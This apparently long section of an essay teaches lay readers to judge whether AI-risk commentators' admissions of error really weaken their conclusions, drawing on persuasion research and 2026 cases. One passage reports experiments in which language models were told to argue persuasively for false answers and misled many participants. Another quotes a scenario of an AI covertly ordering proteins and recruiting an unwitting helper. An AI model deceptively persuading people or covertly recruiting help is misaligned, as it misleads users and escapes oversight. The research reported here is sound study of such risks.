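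Giving up the idea of a sudden leap in AI capabilities is a load-bearing concession for anyone who feared that one system would surpass everyone before people could react. It would matter much less to someone who accepted Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't depend on a leap. In Garfinkel's community, a wider range of worries about AI replaced that fear, and people became more interested in spreading their efforts across many ways of helping the long-term future.

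Garfinkel's is a weaker case than Litt's because he had no dated statement of his earlier view to retract, and he warned that he might be exaggerating how alarmed everyone had been. He also doubted that new evidence could explain the whole shift, so it is unclear how much of it came from people following one another.

A load-bearing concession can be sincere but wrong, and some of the shift now looks mistaken. Anyone who decided between 2017 and 2020 that very advanced AI was further off than they had feared has since had good reason to move back toward their earlier view.

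Published conversions probably overstate how often people move towards concern about AI. People who start to worry have a cause to promote and a reason to explain the change, whereas those who stop worrying may just move on to other work.

### Cheap conversions and rewarded ones

Matthews made his admission eleven years after his article. By then, few people who followed AI still thought it unimportant, so we learn less about him from the admission than we would have from an earlier one.

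Suppose a hundred commentators reject a claim, and half of them follow the evidence while the other half follow the crowd. While the claim is still unpopular, 20 of the evidence-followers and 2 of the crowd-followers admit they were wrong. Once nearly everyone accepts the claim, another 28 evidence-followers and 46 crowd-followers do the same. An early convert therefore has a 20 in 22 chance, or about 91 per cent, of being an evidence-follower. A late convert has a 28 in 74 chance, or about 38 per cent, which is lower than the 50 per cent chance for a commentator picked at random.

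A concession can be load-bearing even if it comes late. Matthews's conclusion depended on his claim as much in 2026 as it had in 2015, so giving up the claim obliged him to change the conclusion, no matter how many people had given it up before him. Aaronson's admission that September, after AI had solved a Millennium Problem, was also late and load-bearing.

| Concession | How settled the matter was | What it cost | What the speaker stood to gain |
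| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Interest was growing, but no academic field had taken the subject up | Reversing a published critique and committing grants to a disputed cause | Closer ties with people he now called his natural peer group |
| Garfinkel on his post | Commenters were still arguing about it | The overall claim of his own post | A name for fairness |
| Matthews, 2026 | Few who followed AI still thought it unimportant | Disowning an article he had defended against his friends | Agreement with his employer |
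| Litt, August 2026 | A leading mathematician already thought one AI proof good enough for the *Annals* | $750 | Press attention and a name for fairness |

Litt's concession falls somewhere in the middle. When he first said he expected to lose, plenty of people disagreed. One commenter on Besiroglu's market put AI's chances below 10% when the market had a little over four years left. Even in November, a week before Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters expected a proof in 2035, according to a post by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes. Litt had said that an AI proving it alone would settle the bet. This proof wouldn't strictly have counted because Alpöge worked on it too, but conceding after it would have been much easier.

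The other worry is that a convert may gain money or attention by converting. Matthews now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky steered towards AI risk. Matthews discloses this, and he may have taken the job because his views had changed. Still, an essay praising the people who worried early about AI is unlikely to trouble his employer. Readers can check his two rules of thumb against what happened even if they don't trust his sincerity at all.

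Karnofsky himself said he thought his changing social circle had influenced him, though he called the effect "relatively minor". He mentioned that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who used to work at Bostrom's institute. People are poor judges of how their friends have affected their opinions, so his estimate is weak evidence. The reception of Bostrom's book is better evidence, because it was public and went against his prediction.

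Be Giant wrote in its headline that Litt had "suddenly" changed his mind, but he had announced six months earlier that he expected to lose and had described a year of gradual change before that. A headline about a gradual change would have attracted fewer readers. A commentator who wants an audience therefore has a reason to make a change of mind sound more abrupt and more complete than it was.

None of the three did that in his own account. Karnofsky kept a list of complaints about effective altruists and said he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind. Matthews still doubts that AI will run robot factories in the desert any time soon. Litt insists that the models lack many of the skills mathematicians use. Remarks like these do little to please a convert's new allies, which makes the rest of his account somewhat easier to believe.

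Garfinkel thought Karnofsky's account could be a reason to trust Karnofsky's future judgement more. Rohrer and colleagues similarly suggest treating a public admission as a credible signal that someone cares about getting things right, because it may harm them. But they also want such admissions to become routine, and they offered contributors a publication, which they hoped would be a reward. If they succeed, an admission will be weaker evidence of the person's character. Readers would still be better off, because they would learn about many errors that researchers now keep to themselves.

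## How readers respond to concessions

Rohrer and colleagues want readers to give people credit for admitting mistakes. That could backfire if readers give as much credit for a trivial admission as for a damaging one. The relevant experiments mostly used advertisements, forum debates and chatbots, so they apply only loosely to commentary on AI risk. An advertiser who mentions a drawback, or a debater who grants an opponent's point, usually isn't taking back an earlier claim the way Pell took back her forecast about translators.

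### Mentioning the other side

Researchers call a persuasive message one-sided if it ignores opposing arguments and two-sided if it discusses them. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, summarised his 1999 meta-analysis of experiments comparing the two. Across 42 studies, messages that rebutted opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without rebutting them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of −0.05.

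These effects are small. If half of all readers are persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.08 corresponds to one message persuading 54 per cent of its readers and the other 46 per cent. Still, they suggest that Pell would persuade slightly more readers by writing "I was wrong about translators, but my case never rested on them" than by staying silent, and slightly fewer by writing only "I was wrong about translators". Commentators therefore have a slight incentive to attach a "but" to every admission, even one that ought to change their conclusion.

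The effects are also unreliable. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, combined two-sided messages that rebut the opposing arguments with those that don't, across 107 studies and 20,111 participants. The average correlation was −0.002, the smallest for any of the 30 design choices they examined. They estimated that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27. At either extreme, one message would persuade about 64 per cent of readers and the other about 36 per cent. Combining the two kinds of message must account for some of that range. But specifying a condition, such as the type of audience, rarely made the direction of the effect predictable. Only 15 of the 30 choices had enough studies to check this, and in 90 of the 93 cases drawn from them, the plausible results still included effects in both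 directions.

(O'Keefe and Hoeken left out a 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising by Eisend, because it included several results from the same participants.)

O'Keefe's summary is more encouraging about listing one's premises in advance. In 18 studies, messages that stated their supporting arguments more fully were more persuasive, with a correlation of about 0.14. Those messages didn't identify which of their arguments were likely to fail, so a commentator who did that might be less persuasive.

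### Small flaws and large ones

None of these averages separates important objections from trivial ones. Advertising researchers have paid more attention to the difference, since an advertiser who plans to admit a flaw has to choose which one. Crowley and Hoyer (1994) proposed a framework for two-sided advertising that covers how important the admitted flaw is and how it relates to the product's other qualities. A carmaker might admit that a car is slow, for example, because buyers will infer that it is cheap to run. Pell's confession of timidity works the same way, because it implies that she saw the danger clearly.

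Mentioning a small flaw can even help, which Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala call the blemishing effect. They argue that a weak piece of bad news makes the good things people have already heard about a product stand out more. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they tested the idea with hiking boots, chocolate bars and champagne glasses. The effect holds only under certain conditions, and because the theory concerns weak flaws, it gives no reason to expect a serious one to help.

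If people judge arguments the way they judge hiking boots, a reader who already likes Pell's case may like it better after she concedes the point about translators. But the concession should have lowered the probability of her conclusion by 0.8 of a percentage point.

A seller who admits a more serious flaw may seem more honest, but the buyer now knows about the flaw and may be less inclined to buy. Studies of whether two-sided advertisements increase people's intention to buy have had mixed results, perhaps partly because the admitted flaws differed in importance. Researchers have since varied importance deliberately in experiments with online product reviews. But shoppers can easily tell that a laptop's battery matters more than its box, while a novice reading about AI may have no idea whether a conceded point about training methods is important or minor. Evidence that shoppers judge product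 flaws well therefore wouldn't show that readers can judge concessions about AI.

O'Keefe reports that people who think harder about a message, for instance because the topic affects them personally, respond more to the difference between strong and weak arguments. They might also be better at noticing how much a writer gives up by making a concession, provided they can follow the argument. This is a guess, because the experiments he describes varied the quality of the arguments and included no concessions.

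### Conceding to a stranger online

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post their opinions and invite others to argue them out of them. A poster who is persuaded awards a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them. The forum therefore records when people say they have changed their minds, which few other collections of arguments do.

In *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) used these records to test the old claim that concessions persuade. They worked with pairs of replies on similar topics from the same discussion, only one of which had won a delta. They looked for replies that agreed with something another person had said and then disagreed, using "but", "though", "however" or "while". An expert labelled one set of examples, and paid online workers labelled two more.

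| Set | Concessions in winning replies | Concessions in losing replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 99 | 130 |
| Online workers, first set | 78 | 101 |
| Online workers, second set | 85 | 83 |

Only the first of the workers' sets showed a statistically significant difference, with more concessions in the losing replies. That difference may mean little, because the losing replies used the four words more often in general (about 7,500 times, against 5,500 in the winning replies). The workers also often disagreed about what counted as a concession.

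Musi and colleagues suggest that concessions don't stand out on ChangeMyView because the forum requires courtesy, so readers treat "you're right, but" as routine. Among Yahoo News comments that other people had labelled as persuasive or not, their software found concessions in 49 per cent of the persuasive ones and 33 per cent of the rest. The software was not very accurate, and the labels show which comments onlookers found persuasive, not whether anyone changed their mind. If the difference is real, people may expect concessions to persuade more than they do.

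In one experiment, readers gave higher ratings to essays that presented opposing arguments and rebutted them, but adding a concession before the rebuttal didn't make the arguments seem any better.

*Change My View*, by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, reached the opposite conclusion from the same collection of debates. They had a language model label ten strategies in the replies from 3,051 discussions, then tested which strategies predicted a delta. "Conceding and compromising" was the best predictor, with a coefficient of +0.86, followed by empathy at +0.39. Challenging the other person's assumptions had a coefficient of −0.37, and even "logical reasoning and evidence" had a slightly negative one.

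They also explain why concession might help people reason, as well as making them feel better disposed. In their model, two people see the same evidence but differ over a background claim that determines what the evidence means. The model contains a quantity they call evidential leverage, which has the same formula as load. If the two people agree about the load, then:

disagreement about the conclusion = load × disagreement about the claim

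Suppose Pell is 75 per cent sure that nobody will learn to control AI in time, and Garrick is 25 per cent sure. If both accept her load of 72 points for that claim, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by 36 points. If she concedes enough to drop to 50 per cent, they differ by 18 points. The claim about the translators has a load of one point, so even if they disagreed about it completely, settling it would bring their estimates at most one point closer.

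Freeborn and colleagues conclude that it matters where in an argument someone concedes. This is the closest the research comes to predicting that load-bearing concessions work better than peripheral ones, but their data can't be used to test that prediction because they didn't code the importance of the conceded points. Musi and colleagues didn't code it either.

The model's assumption about load is also strong. The difficulty of alignment had a load of 77 points in Soares's figures and less than half a point in the superforecasters' figures. Soares and the superforecasters could agree completely about how hard alignment is and still disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe.

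Differences in method could explain why the two studies disagree. Musi and colleagues counted a particular wording, whereas Freeborn and colleagues used a language model to label a broader category that included compromise. People checked only a small sample of the model's labels. Musi and colleagues also compared replies within the same discussion, which helps to rule out the explanation that people simply concede more in friendly discussions about easy topics. Freeborn and colleagues say that politeness, topic and reply length could still explain some of their result. Some of the labelled replies may also have come from the original posters. A poster about to award a delta will naturally concede something first, which would inflate the coefficient.

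On balance, the evidence that granting a point changes minds is weak. The example Freeborn and colleagues give also shows how little a writer may give up in a persuasive concession. Someone had argued that a well-paid, unpleasant job is better than a badly paid, enjoyable one. A second writer replied successfully by agreeing that more money makes people happier up to a point, then arguing that beyond that point loving your work matters more. The second writer gave up nothing, because someone can think enjoyment matters more above a comfortable income and still agree that poverty is unpleasant.

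### Admitting a mistake

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) studied what happens when a speaker takes back a claim. They had 120 people chat with a sociable chatbot called Drew, which made small talk and then a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, one group read a correction on a web page, another got it from an expert chatbot called Dr Kerry, and the third got it from Drew itself.

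All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. But people rated Drew more trustworthy when Drew made the correction (5.59 on a seven-point scale) than when Dr Kerry (4.79) or the web page (4.76) did. Those gaps are a little over 0.6 of a standard deviation, much larger than the effects of two-sided messages. Drew's expertise ratings showed a similar gap. One participant said that a willingness to check and correct its own statements made Drew "appear more honest".

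Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repairs an error without damaging credibility. Their design doesn't quite show that, because people rated Drew only at the end and every group had seen it make a mistake. Drew may have lost some trust in all three groups, and lost the least when it corrected itself. People in the self-correction group also spent longer talking to Drew, which may have improved their ratings. The experiment does show that it's better to correct yourself than to have someone else do it, which is useful for Garrick if his critics are about to publish his old column.

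The errors about spinach and sleep were both minor, and Sen and Lee didn't compare them with serious ones, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted Drew less after learning that most of its advice depended on the mistake. It also gave Drew no chance to make excuses. Sen and Lee summarise earlier research on robots, which found that neither apologies nor explanations fully restored trust after repeated failures, but showing that the robot had improved could raise trust above its original level. If people judge commentators similarly, Garrick would do better to make a more accurate forecast than to explain why the last one failed.

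The more people liked Drew and confided in it, the more its correction changed their beliefs. Liking Drew made no such difference when the correction came from the web page or Dr Kerry. If the same is true of commentators, Pell's admirers might take a retraction from her more seriously than the same correction from Garrick.

Sen and Lee also mention an experiment in which people thought computer agents that corrected their own errors were more capable than agents that made none. A commentator could exploit this by regularly admitting small mistakes, and these experiments provide no evidence that readers would recognize the tactic.

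### When an AI persuader gives up

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, published four experiments on a different kind of concession, one the speaker had been told not to make. People answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth) told to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, which was sometimes false.

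People were bad at noticing an unreliable adviser unless the researchers told them the right answers as they went along. In the last conversation of the third experiment, the adviser always tried to talk people out of a correct answer they felt sure of. An adviser that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations succeeded with 21 per cent of the people who had received feedback and 48 per cent of those who hadn't. Readers of AI risk commentary mostly don't get such feedback, because the central claims may go unsettled for years. Even people who received feedback couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was making honest errors or had instructions to mislead them.

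Across the experiments, people who were 90 per cent confident in their first answer were about 17 percentage points easier to persuade of a truth than of a falsehood. For people who were 50 per cent confident, the difference was about one point. A novice is probably closer to the second group.

Sometimes the model abandoned its assigned answer and admitted that the other one was right. It did this in 8.0 per cent of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, and in one of the 1,467 in which it had to defend the truth. All of these concessions were load-bearing, since the model gave up its conclusion, so the experiments don't compare load-bearing concessions with minor ones.

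The two groups of conversations were almost the same size, and 118 of the 119 concessions came from the group with false answers. Someone who initially thought the assigned answer was equally likely to be true or false could therefore be 99 per cent sure it was false after seeing a concession. Seeing no concession would lower the chance that the answer was false only slightly, from 50 to about 48 per cent.

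The models also made polite remarks such as "I get why you'd think that, but...", somewhat more often when they were defending a falsehood. By a rough calculation, hearing one would raise the chance that the answer was false from 50 to about 55 per cent. The models persuaded people less often in conversations containing these remarks, perhaps because they made them to people who were already resisting.

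A sign is informative when it appears much more often in one situation than in the other. Any speaker can say "I see your point", whether they are right or wrong, because they give up nothing by saying it. The same is true of peripheral concessions, since a commentator with a bad argument can find a harmless error to admit as easily as one with a good argument. By contrast, the model defeated the purpose it had been given when it abandoned its assigned answer, and it almost never did so unless that answer was false.

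Some falsehoods were especially hard to defend. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the model had to argue that it would reach half its ten-day size on day 5. The right answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more by day 10. Models assigned the false answer conceded 54 per cent of the time, and this question produced 48 per cent of all concessions. The other 29 questions produced about 60 concessions, nearly all from models defending false answers, and 11 of those questions produced none. Concessions evidently depend on how easily someone can expose a mistake as well as on whether there is one, and few arguments about AI catastrophe are as easy to check as the sourdough question.

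Among the conversations with false answers, the model also conceded more often when the other person disagreed at the start (11.0 per cent of conversations) than when they agreed (2.6 per cent). That is some reason to expect more concessions in a hostile interview than in a commentator's own newsletter. Yudkowsky made a concession of this sort when he replied "Sure" after Ngo told him that his old argument was incorrect. But about a fifth of the models' concessions came in their first message, before anyone could argue back.

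These results may not carry over to people like Pell and Garrick. The model was arguing for wrong answers to questions it could usually have answered correctly if asked, whereas commentators mostly believe what they say. An unplanned admission from Pell would be good evidence that she privately doubts a claim, but evidence against the claim only to the extent that her doubts are well founded. A commentator who is sincerely mistaken may never make such an admission.

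The human advisers in the fourth experiment conceded in 39 of 614 conversations, and 41 per cent of those concessions came in the adviser's first message. The advisers were anonymous and arguing for answers the researchers had assigned, so they lost little by conceding. Concessions are probably rarer from commentators who have spent years defending a position, because they have a reputation to protect.

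With practice, speakers may also stop making the concessions that suggest they are defending a falsehood. GPT-5 didn't concede once in 702 conversations, although it was defending a falsehood in roughly a third of them. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 per cent of the conversations in which it defended a false answer. In the final conversations of that experiment, GPT-5 talked people out of a correct answer 63 per cent of the time. A chief executive with good media training may be just as hard to catch out.

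## Checks a reader without expertise can make

Most commentators leave a record of articles, talks and recommendations, and comparing it with a later admission takes patience more than expertise. This record is useful because a well-trained speaker may reveal nothing in an interview. Eight checks are worth making. The first three are about how much the speaker conceded, so a reader in a hurry can stop after them.

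### The eight checks

1. Find the old claim in the commentator's own words. If it was in the title, the summary or the first reason, it was probably central. If it was an aside near the end, it was probably peripheral. Don't rely on the version in the admission, which may be milder. Position can mislead, since editors often write the headlines and writers often lead with their most vivid reason, as Soares may have done with Mickey Mouse's broom.

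2. Apply the deletion test to the old piece: cross out the claim, then put in its opposite. This separates load-bearing concessions from peripheral ones. Novices can go wrong here when one claim quietly supports several others, as instrumental convergence does in Carlsmith's argument.

3. Compare the speaker's probability, date or recommendation before and after. If it stays the same after a concession on a central claim, there is usually an excuse or a condition attached. If it becomes more extreme, the concession may be flattering. Recommendations are the best thing to compare, because a commentator can take a few points off a probability without asking anybody to act differently. But other news from the same months may explain the change.

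4. Search for the speaker's name together with the names of their main critics, and see what the critics had been asking for. If Pell's critics have spent three years asking about the control of AI and she admits a mistake about translators, her concession is probably peripheral. If only her allies are pleased, it may be flattering. Critics are poor guides to load, though, because they often press hardest on whichever error is easiest to prove.

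5. Test any excuse. Look for people who foresaw the event for the right reason, and ask whether the speaker also puts successes down to luck. This is the main check for excusing concessions. It can be unfair to someone whose excuse is true, if the only person who foresaw the event was lucky.

6. Look for a new prediction with a date. People who have changed their minds should expect something different from what they expected before, whereas a conditional concession often comes with no prediction, or with one that can't fail. Schneier and Rafi (2026), in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, were confident that AI would one day be creative enough for truly new mathematics. They said it might take "a few months, a few years or a few decades", though they guessed sooner rather than later. They weren't conceding anything, but a forecast like that would be no use in a concession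 either. A date can mislead as well, if the prediction is one that everybody already accepts.

7. Wait a few months, then search the speaker's newer work for the conceded claim, and reopen the original page to see whether it has a correction. After a conditional concession, the old claim sometimes comes back without its condition. A missing correction proves little, since few commentators add them and some don't control the site.

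8. Note when the admission came. Ajeya Cotra revisited her software forecast ten months early in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), when waiting until December would have been easier. An admission made before the point was undeniable is better evidence that the speaker follows the evidence. But timing has no bearing on load, and an early admission can simply be hasty.

The table gives the usual result of each check for each kind of concession.

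| Check | Load-bearing | Peripheral | Flattering | Excusing | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place of the old claim | Title, summary or main reason | An aside or minor example | Often the conclusion itself | Anywhere | Often prominent |
| Deletion and opposite | Conclusion weakens or fails | Little changes | Correction strengthens the conclusion | Depends on the claim | Conclusion weakens until the speaker adds the qualifier |
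| Before and after | Changes, or ought to | No change | More extreme | Little or no change | No change |
| Critics' demands | Critics wanted this | Critics wanted something else | Allies are pleased | Critics wanted it without the excuse | Critics wanted it without the condition |
| Excuse | Doesn't rescue the conclusion | Hardly needed | A virtue, such as caution | Protects the reasoning | Often none |
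| New prediction | Differs from the old one | Same as before | A bolder version | Old forecast with a later date | None, or no clear threshold |
| Later work | Claim gone, argument rebuilt | Claim gone, argument the same | Thesis returns in a stronger form | Same reasoning returns | Claim returns without the condition |
| Timing | Best evidence if early | Often once the error is plain | Any time | After the forecast fails | As contrary evidence builds up |

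Few real concessions fit the same column in every row. Two from 2026 that don't are good practice. One is from someone who warns about AI risk, and the other is from someone who doubts it.

### Wiblin on thinking time

Rob Wiblin presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to tackle problems such as AI risk. The speed of AI progress worries him. But in January 2026 he explained why many people had come to expect AGI later than they used to (Wiblin 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*).

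One reason was "inference scaling", which means giving a model more computing power to think about each question. Wiblin said this appeared to account for more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It was expensive, and companies couldn't repeat the increase until chipmakers had produced many more chips. He therefore saw less reason to expect progress in 2026 and 2027 to match that of 2025.

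In July, Wiblin (2026) said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he needed to "partially or significantly walk back" this point. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had analysed METR's software tasks and found that as the tasks AI could manage got longer, the cost of having AI complete them stayed at around 3 per cent of what a person would cost.

In July he recalled having suggested that more than half of the gains in 2025 "might have been" due to inference scaling. In January he had said more than two-thirds, and "it does appear". The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the January one covered only reasoning models, but the July version is noticeably softer. The claim was the second of three technical reasons and wasn't in the episode's title or summary.

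If a reader crosses out the claim about thinking time, Wiblin's other points remain. He had also said that skill at mathematics and coding wasn't carrying over to jobs like booking a flight, that the training method behind reasoning models was very inefficient, and that AI doesn't learn on the job as people do. His dates would move somewhat earlier, but his closing message, that even ten years isn't long enough to prepare, would be just as strong.

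In January he said he would be "pretty shocked" to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but found 2028 imaginable and 2029 or 2030 plausible. In July he moved each of these dates roughly a year earlier. He gave five reasons for expecting AGI sooner, including the cost of thinking time, but didn't say how much each had contributed. He had also declined to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but now thought the benefits of slowing down were close to outweighing the drawbacks.

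So the concession was load-bearing for his dates, though other arguments also supported them, and minor for his warning. It was also slightly flattering, because giving up a reason to expect slower progress makes a warning more urgent. He says most of the people he reads had shifted their dates by a similar amount, so he wasn't conceding a point to opponents.

He did report evidence against fast progress in the same episode. AI agents were managing a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, and both were losing money. The agent running the café had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. He said that if such businesses began to compete successfully with human managers, he would see it as a big sign that AGI was close. Readers can watch for this.

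He called the January episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published", because, he said, everything changed as he was finishing the research. This excuse is only partly right. He meant the much better coding agents that arrived in December, but he had already mentioned them in January. He thought then that if they did work, it would be because the company had trained them for that kind of task, and that skill at reasoning still wasn't spreading to other work by itself. He does deserve credit for saying in January, before the outcome was known, that he wasn't very confident the case for a slowdown was right, since AI companies had always found something new to scale up.

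His new forecasts have dates but no probabilities. Fully automated research in 2026 would have proved him wrong, but he calls his forecast for 2028 only "plausible", which no outcome that year can contradict. It is much easier to check his statement that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for over $200 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year.

He changed his mind long before anyone had settled the question, based on what he called "just one analysis of one benchmark". That is commendable, but in the same episode he also conceded a point too soon. A year or two earlier he had thought AI might be about to bring a renaissance in mathematics, and in July he said this hadn't happened, "at least not yet". Four weeks later OpenAI released its ten results, and by the end of November Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

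A novice could do all of this but might miss a problem with the concession itself. In January Wiblin had claimed that longer thinking produced most of the gains and that it was making AI too expensive to keep improving that way. Redwood's result about cost counts heavily against the second claim but much less against the first, because longer thinking may still produce most of the gains even if it is cheap. Wiblin says models now think for hundreds or thousands of times longer than they did several years ago.

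### Smith and the chatbot

The first check is easy to apply to Noah Smith, who writes a blog mostly about economics, because his old claim is the title of *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Smith, 2023). The subtitle was "It's just a chatbot, dude." LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind ChatGPT.

Three years later, Smith (2026) titled a section of *Updated thoughts on AI risk* "What I got wrong three years ago". He had argued that LLMs could only talk, so they could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it, which he thought unlikely, or by teaching them how. He hadn't foreseen "vibe-coding", in which people describe the software they want and AI writes it. He called this "a big miss", because an AI that can write and run programs can do harm without persuading anyone.

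The deletion test is just as easy. Once the models can act, his short list of dangers no longer covers everything they might do, so the title doesn't follow. For example, he now thinks that AI could stop the software that runs the world's tractors and harvesters, and that people would begin to starve within weeks.

His conclusion also changed. He said his worries had "shifted materially", and that what kept him awake was a terrorist using AI to design a hundred viruses and hack into laboratories to make them. He didn't give a probability. He still thought that an army of robots was highly unlikely to exterminate humanity in the near future, and that a very advanced AI would probably see the advantages of peaceful coexistence.

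Smith qualified his concession by saying he would still have been correct if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs" in 2023, since a chatbot is only one way of using the technology. This is true, and the old post does use "chatbots" in its subtitle and opening sentence, but its title uses "LLMs". His mistake was to treat the two as the same thing. The narrower claim would not have reassured anyone worried about what the technology might do next. Since he changed his conclusion anyway, the qualifier does little harm and doesn't make the concession conditional.

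Smith also offered the excuse that his picture of the danger was close to Yudkowsky's in 2022. He quoted Yudkowsky's passage, so readers can compare the two. In it, an AI gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins, and bribes or persuades someone who has "no idea they're dealing with an AGI" to mix the results. Smith described this as AI teaching people to build nanomachinery. But the AI in the passage is ordering supplies and hiring help for its own plan, which is much closer to what Smith missed than to what he predicted. He also argued that vibe-coding needed technical advances that didn't exist in early 2023. He then said he should probably have seen it coming regardless, so he wasn't relying on either excuse.

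Critics had wanted this admission, and one reader who had criticised his posts on AI in 2023 thanked him for it in the comments. Other readers had asked why his tone had become so gloomy. He told them that his rabbit had been ill and that he had been in a bad mood when he wrote the previous post, about AI eventually taking charge of civilisation. His mood explained the tone of that post, but he was clear that his greater fear of catastrophe was a real change of mind. Readers who judge by tone would have treated the bad mood and the change of mind as the same thing.

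Smith's concession is weakest on new predictions. The closest he came to one was saying that if farm software failed ten years from now, there was a good chance too few human programmers would be left to repair it. Nobody can test that soon, and a forecast about automated laboratories by 2028 would have been more useful.

Smith's later work is consistent with his concession, which was about what language models can do. In September, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), he wanted to make sceptics "properly scared". In November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he wrote that he was increasingly sceptical of the debate over whether AI will rapidly improve itself, and thought it might be the wrong thing to argue about. This doesn't withdraw the concession, because someone can accept that language models write dangerous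 software while doubting that the speed of self-improvement is what matters.

He was late to concede that AI could write software, which tens of thousands of programmers had been saying since December, but not to conclude that AI might kill most of humanity, which many people still dispute. So the admission was load-bearing, despite the excuse and the qualifier.

### Anderson's criteria

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes criteria for a similar reader, someone with a high-school education and a web browser who has to decide which scientists to trust. She asks whether the scientists are expert, honest, and accountable to other people who know the subject.

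She ranks expertise in eight steps, from laypeople up to leaders of the field. The weight a reader gives to testimony should rise most steeply from the sixth step, where people regularly publish research in the field. Conflicts of interest, earlier fraud, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents count against a speaker's honesty. Under her third heading, the worst signs include avoiding peer review and what she calls dialogic irrationality, which means repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation.

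Anderson's example is a person who says there are no fossils between one species and another. A palaeontologist lists a series of them leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the person simply repeats the claim. A reader can see that this isn't an answer without knowing any palaeontology. Anderson then imagines a better reply, that two of the animals in the series were reptiles. This is false, but it has the form of a reasoned answer, so the test no longer counts against the person.

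Conditional concessions have that form too. When Pell says that today's control methods won't work on cleverer systems, she is responding to the evidence, so she passes Anderson's test. Readers also need to check for a new prediction, because a speaker can respond to the evidence every time without ever making a claim that could turn out to be false.

The seventh check, whether someone repeats a claim they publicly gave up, goes a little further than Anderson's test. The denier in her example never agreed that the fossils existed, but someone who gives up a claim and makes it again a year later has contradicted themselves, and a reader can show this with two quotations. Her test also works only where a reader can verify that the two sides have engaged with each other. The seventh check doesn't require this, because the concession is itself on record.

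Other parts of her list fit AI risk badly. She counts it against people if they take their ideas to the press before making their case to experts. Wiblin, Smith and most other commentators publish straight to the public, so this wouldn't help a reader choose between them. She also advises laypeople to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts where one exists and otherwise suspend judgement. There is no such consensus on the chance of an AI catastrophe, but a reader can suspend judgement about AI and still check a concession, which only requires finding out what has changed in one person's argument.

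Anderson thinks most people can apply her criteria but many Americans aren't inclined to. She blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a habit of distrusting experts whose findings offend one's values. Readers of AI commentary probably have the same problem and will run the eight checks on commentators they dislike but not on those they admire. It helps to start with a commentator whose conclusion you share.

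### Selective quotation and missing structure

Both cases contain sentences that would mislead a reader who saw them alone. A critic could quote Wiblin's remark that the episode was the worst-timed thing he had ever published as if he had retracted it, when he stood by much of it. Smith's opponents could quote the line about his bad mood to suggest that he changed his mind because of a rabbit, and his admirers could quote only the line that he would have been correct about chatbots. A reader can usually avoid being misled by searching for the exact words and reading the paragraphs before and after them.

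A paraphrase is harder to check than a quotation. When Aaronson described what sceptical computer scientists used to say about AI, he was writing twenty years later and in his own words. He may well remember correctly, but nobody could use his account to hold any one sceptic to a specific claim.

Some authors never say what their conclusion rests on, which makes the deletion test hard to apply. In *My AI vibes are shifting*, a forum post written in about half an hour, the author's estimated chance of catastrophe falls from 5 per cent to around 1 per cent "vibewise". The post separates the risk facing any civilisation like ours from the risk specific to our own recent history, but a reader given only the 5 and 1 per cent figures couldn't tell which belief had changed or what might change it back. The author is candid about this and makes no strong claims, but the number looks precise and somebody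 could easily quote it without the caveats.

Sarah Constantin makes these checks easier in *Rethinking AI*. She named the post she no longer stood by, *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, from April 2023. She said its argument had mostly "rested on" doubting that machine learning would acquire whatever makes human intelligence special, and that she no longer doubted it. She also listed beliefs she still held, including that AI can't master the physical world without experimenting in it, and offered to bet that no drug would reach clinical trials without some laboratory testing outside the body first. She said she didn't know what would follow if AI did match people.

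An author can be wrong about what an old argument rested on, or tidy it up afterwards, so even Constantin's readers should look at the 2023 post. If an author hasn't explained what the argument rested on, a reader can publicly ask which reasons the author would have to lose before changing the conclusion. A refusal to answer doesn't prove anything, but an answer gives everyone a text to check later concessions against.

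### When the checks need expertise after all

Levy objects that novices lack the expertise to apply such criteria in any depth. That is more of a problem for some of these checks than others. Comparing a date in January with a date in July requires no expertise. Testing an excuse requires some, because the reader must judge whether the people who foresaw an event did so for the right reason. The deletion test can require a lot, as Wiblin's two claims about thinking time show.

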